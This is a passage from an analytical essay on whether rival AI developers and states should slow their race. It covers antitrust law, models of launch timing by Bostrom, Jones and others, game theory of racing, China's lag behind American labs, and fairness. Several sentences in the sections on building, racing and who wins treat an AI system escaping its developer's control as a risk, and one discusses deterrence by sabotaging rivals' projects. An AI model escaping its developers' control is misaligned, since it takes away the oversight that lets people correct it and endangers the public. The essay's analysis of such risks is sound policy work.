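Amodei nevertheless thinks one company's good example can spread to its rivals. He says he has told new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Rivals do sometimes match a commitment, as OpenAI did when it promised to admit evaluators. But admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, and copying a long delay would slow it much more.

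### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Labs that agree to slow their research are agreeing not to compete, as members of a cartel do, even if their aim is safety rather than the higher prices that cartels usually seek. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The European Union's basic treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", but allows exceptions when consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

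Antitrust authorities have acted against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were delaying equipment that would have protected the public, whereas a safety pause would delay a dangerous technology.

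That difference may not be a sufficient defence in an American court. In the 1970s a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. An agreement on testing standards would be easier to defend than one to train smaller models.

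Antitrust law lets each company slow down by itself, and companies may jointly ask Congress to restrict them all. If Congress then limits how fast they may develop the technology, they are obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. A public promise to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, because the authorities could treat it as an invitation to collude. Companies in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back if the others will, need this kind of assurance, so antitrust law can obstruct the simplest way of reaching mutual restraint.

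Existing antitrust exemptions help only partly. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standards work by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the authorities face lower damages if they lose. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts a member's research outside the venture. The Defense Production Act allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it to slow AI research, officials would have to show that slower development served national defence.

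The White House accord does not remove the uncertainty. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Congress could create an antitrust exemption for agreements on safety and the pace of research, while leaving agreements on prices and sales illegal. Gan thinks his model supports this distinction. A lab that does less research can use the freed computing power to serve customers, so a research cap need not reduce the supply of existing services. But customers would wait longer for better ones, and Gan does not claim an exemption would be harmless. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to attend the companies' meetings and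 by setting a date for the exemption to expire.

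## Does irreversibility justify restricting rivalry?

An antitrust exemption would free rival companies from a law that usually serves the public well, so it needs a strong justification. Supporters of restrictions on a race often point out that it could end in a disaster nobody can undo. Their full argument has four premises:

1. The outcome may be irreversible and very bad.
2. Waiting would teach people something useful about it.
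3. Rivalry makes competitors act before anybody has learned it.
4. A restriction would work without causing a comparable harm.

The earlier example of two developers with a possible loss of 40 shows why the argument needs all four conditions. Together they expect 30 if both wait a year and 10 if both try to build now, so a rule that made them wait would raise their expected total by 20. The rule would add nothing if they could withdraw a bad technology without loss, if they learned nothing during the year, or if they would have waited anyway. If the rule caused a harm greater than 20, perhaps by letting a careless outsider build first, it would make matters worse.

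A government will seldom be sure of any of these four premises. If it thinks each is independently 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 percent. A rule that does 20 units of good if they are all true is still worth having if it would do less than about 14 units of harm otherwise. Doubtful premises can therefore justify a restriction only if it would do limited harm when any of them is false.

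### What delay costs

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent many such deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years, while a failure would kill everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 97 percent.

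That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Suppose the risk of failure is 50 percent today. His formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
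| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50 to 45 percent. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait is worthwhile. After 9.4 years, another year would lower the risk by only about 2 percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile at all, and if it falls very quickly, a short wait is enough.

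The figure of 2.5 percent, which assumes that people die at a constant rate and have 40 years left on average, is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. At that rate, the best wait in the second row would be about 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so this method puts the best wait somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

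A larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, as he acknowledges. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If only humanity's survival matters and that other risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait in the second row is about 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen below 1 percent. If the other risk is 0.5 percent a year, the best wait is about 23 years, when the risk from AI is still 4.5 percent.

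In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied the value of economic growth instead of a single launch date. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains, and they value a year of life at six times their annual consumption.

Suppose using AI for one more year adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every later year but carries a 1 percent chance of losing those years. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing only 0.06 of a year's consumption in each later year, which is less than the gain. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then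 equals the gain.

In Jones's model, if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should stop using AI after 40 years. By then they will be consuming 55 times as much, but will have faced a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that people should accept a much higher total risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths.

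Under these models, the danger of an irreversible disaster may still be a good reason to wait, but it has to be weighed against the losses from delay. The result depends heavily on whose lives count and how much people value extra wealth. A short delay is also easier to defend than a long one, because the deaths mount up every year while safety research may produce less and less.

### When people learn only by building

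Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and some safety knowledge may come only from building the technology. Researchers cannot be sure that a safeguard for a weak AI system will work on a much stronger one. Stronger systems may also help with safety research.

Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after the finished system exists. Researchers could learn a great deal by studying it for weeks or months, then continue at a good pace for perhaps another year before returns diminished. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

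Suppose the risk from a technology is 40 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year while developers build it. A year of testing the finished system then halves the remaining risk. A developer that takes six years to build the system and releases it immediately faces a 29 percent risk. One that builds it in five years and tests it for one releases it on the same date with a 15 percent risk.

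The faster plan assumes that the system does no harm during the year of tests. The slower plan would be safer if the system had more than about a 16 percent chance of escaping or being stolen and causing the same disaster. The faster plan also assumes that the developer will stop to test. A developer with a rival close behind will find it hardest to stop at that point, because it will have a finished product to sell.

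Building fast is therefore attractive when most of the useful evidence comes from the finished system and the developer can both contain that system and keep it off the market. Building slowly is better when developers can learn something about the next version from each intermediate one, when merely possessing the technology is dangerous, or when the necessary precautions take years no matter what the technology can do.

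In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect that last condition to hold for AI. Legislatures need time to pass laws and rival governments need time to negotiate, and better models do little to speed up either process. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

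They add that much safety research tests for dangerous abilities, and a warning from such a test does little for a developer that can't risk stopping. Even a good test may leave a lot of doubt. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its real risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80 percent chance of passing each test.

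### When a rule is unnecessary

Fudenberg and Koh found that, even without a rule, a leader may slow down out of self-interest when the hazard is high enough and it can reduce the danger alone. A regulator would then be imposing restraint that the leader would have chosen anyway. But the result weakens when firms can hide their progress, so a government might do better to require disclosure than to limit how fast firms develop the technology.

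Rivals may also overestimate the prize, as some biologists seem to do when they fear being scooped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that governments are making this mistake about AGI. Dominating everyone else might require a large lead, not just building AGI first, as people who favour racing often assume. A laggard can shrink that lead by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres, and a leader whose systems escaped its control would not dominate anyone.

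If they are right, better information would remove some of the pressure to race. But governments would have to believe it, and one that fears conquest may be unwilling to rely on a philosopher's estimate of how large a lead conquest requires.

### The dispute over racing to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most influential cases for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still catch up, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He also argued that a comfortable lead improves safety because it lets a country slow down at the most dangerous stage, which a lead of only two months would not allow.

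Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this for the sake of argument, including that AGI may arrive soon. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, lone racing 4, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers. For example, AI might help a country find its rival's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting. They also lower the value of lone racing to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate its rival.

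| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because A gets 3 either way if B restrains, and gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint if B races. If A has any doubt that B will restrain, it should still race, provided its choice has no effect on B's.

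The case against racing therefore depends on how much A's restraint would lower B's chance of racing. Suppose B is 90 percent likely to race if A does. A's expected value from racing is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If A's restraint would lower B's chance of racing to 50 percent, restraint is worth 1.5 and A should hold back. If it would lower the chance only to 70 percent, restraint is worth 0.9 and A should race. The two choices are equally good at 60 percent.

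Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think US conduct strongly influences China's, partly because they saw little evidence that China was racing when they wrote. They note that extinction might be much worse than defeat, which would make mutual racing less attractive than their table suggests. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is stronger if China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does. His safety argument also requires the leader to use its lead to slow down, which the pressure of a race discourages.

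Countries could also discourage racing by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time, but they doubt it would last. As developers learned to do more with fewer chips, they would no longer need large, easily found data centres. If defences against hacking also improved, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike, which could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that countries can verify and enforce.

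### Rivals outside the rule

A rule that binds only some competitors may let the others win. Americans who oppose slowing AI usually have China in mind. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American work.

Chinese labs follow that work by training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and by using methods that American labs have already shown to work. They can also buy specialised training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale.

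The longer estimate starts from computing power. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that distillation closes about half of this lead. ChinaTalk suspects that other ways of following the American labs close a little more, but admits that the evidence is scarce. The estimate also relies on public release dates. American labs often hold back their best models for months, so their true lead may be about two months longer.

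If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up in six or seven months at their present pace, or in 13 or 14 months if they could go only as fast as their own resources allow. On these rough figures, the United States could pause for six months without losing its lead, but not for two years. The common rule in Gan's model, which adds more than four years, would need China to take part.

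Delaying the release of models would shrink the American lead less than halting their development would. If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have only older ones to learn from. ChinaTalk suggests the lead might even grow. But a delay would not reduce the risk of accidents inside the lab or stop a lab from using its private models to build stronger ones.

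The existence of an outside rival is a strong objection to a long pause by one country and a weaker objection to a short one. Which rival takes over can also matter. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less cooperative states, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security.

### Protected profits and lasting power

Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of government intervention have warned it could mainly protect established AI firms. Suppose a new rule requires tests that cost every developer 10. A newcomer that expects to earn 8 before paying for the tests stays out of the market. An established firm pays the 10 but keeps 30 in profit that the newcomer would have taken, so it gains 20 from the rule. Its support for the rule is then poor evidence that the rule is needed.

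Governments can reduce this advantage by applying the tests only to projects above a certain level of danger, so that small firms making ordinary products don't pay. They can also tax the extra profits or pay for the tests. If they get it wrong, customers will pay too much for a few years, but a later government can open the market again, so the harm is usually reversible unless the firm uses its profits to gain political power that nobody can remove.

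Giving one developer the sole right to build a powerful technology adds the danger that the developer will use it to take lasting control of the country. Suppose several rivals would have a 20 percent chance of causing a permanent disaster, while a single permitted developer would have only a 6 percent chance. If the single developer also had a 10 percent chance of taking lasting control, the total risk would be about 15 percent. If that chance were 15 percent, the total would be about 20 percent, the same as with several rivals, and the restriction would only have replaced one irreversible danger with another.

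A rule that stops everybody at the same point avoids creating such a developer, but it still needs an authority to enforce it, and that authority may also keep its power for too long. Bostrom observes that a pause by a leading firm ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government's moratorium can last longer, and a strict worldwide ban could last forever because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. A more effective restriction may therefore be harder to escape if it proves to be a mistake.

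An expiry date helps because officials then have to argue for continuing the ban instead of for ending it. Without one, they might keep postponing the technology. The drawback is that a developer can prepare to race on the day the ban ends.

### People who never agreed to compete

A bakery owner who loses customers to a better bakery is harmed, but she chose to run a business under rules that also let her buy cheaper flour and better ovens, and if the business fails she can usually find other work. People accept setbacks of this kind because competition benefits most of them over time. Bystanders killed in a catastrophe never agreed to risk their lives for those benefits, and nobody can compensate them.

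Even in ordinary competition, the losers' consent has limits. In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, Hussain (2020) imagines a physics department with two junior professors. At first, each can win a permanent post by doing good enough research, and each has a 50 percent chance. The department then decides to give a post only to the better of the two. The contest is fair and each still has a 50 percent chance, but each now has a powerful reason to disregard the harm her success does to the other.

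Hussain thinks this is a moral defect in the rules, even if the two professors remain friends. The defect matters because a permanent post is important and they can't easily leave, whereas a casual game of tennis is unimportant and easy to quit. He also argues that scarcity alone doesn't create rivalry. If two patients need the only available kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play a tennis match for it. The patients' interests conflict in both cases, but only the match makes them compete against each other.

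He proposes distributing some important goods without competition, or lowering the stakes. A society could guarantee everybody basic health care and limit how much better the care of the rich could be, then let people compete for the rest. In a technology race, it could similarly guarantee everybody access to the benefits and limit the winner's power. Patents, government contracts and export rules already affect how much the winner gets, so governments partly decide how fierce a race will be.

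One objection is that fiercer competition might make everybody richer. Hussain replies that institutions should respect the relationships between citizens as well as increase their wealth. He compares this to a hiring rule that excluded women, which would be wrong even if it raised output. Another objection is that his view would cost too much. He answers that fixed standards can still reward hard work, that competition also wastes money on advertising and self-promotion, and that European social democracies remain productive while limiting what people must compete for.

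Hussain's first reply is less convincing when the gains go to people outside the contest. If rivalry between two laboratories would produce a vaccine a year sooner, patients could reasonably object to a rule that protected the researchers' goodwill towards each other. His account also concerns citizens who share institutions, and it is unclear how much of it applies to companies or hostile states. But he thinks all human beings owe each other some concern for survival, so no institution that people cannot leave should make them compete to survive.

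Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also weakened by the fact that a patient consents to an operation, while a developer that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody without their consent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He also allows the risk in his model to be read as the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, killing 96 percent of humanity would be worthwhile if the survivors could live for 1,400 years, and very few people would agree to that.

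The same objection applies to a pause, however. A woman who dies waiting for a technology that might have saved her did not consent to the wait. Either way, some people will bear an irreversible loss they did not choose. This is a reason to give the decision to institutions that answer to everyone who might bear such a loss, rather than to the most confident developer.

### What the argument permits

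Even when all four premises hold, they support limiting only the step that nobody can undo and that rivals have reason to rush. A developer can delete a model it has kept private, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing a dangerous model therefore needs more caution than training it, unless the model might escape or be stolen during training, in which case the limit has to come earlier.

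The limit should last only while people are using the time to learn. A government could name the tests researchers should complete during a pause, publish the results, and let the pause lapse unless the results justified an extension. If a rival not bound by the limit were six months behind, the government would also have to plan for what happens once the rival catches up.

AI companies under such a limit could still compete over everything else, including customers, prices, better products built from existing models, and safety research. The argument from irreversibility doesn't support an agreement on prices, because a company that cuts its price too far can raise it again the next day.
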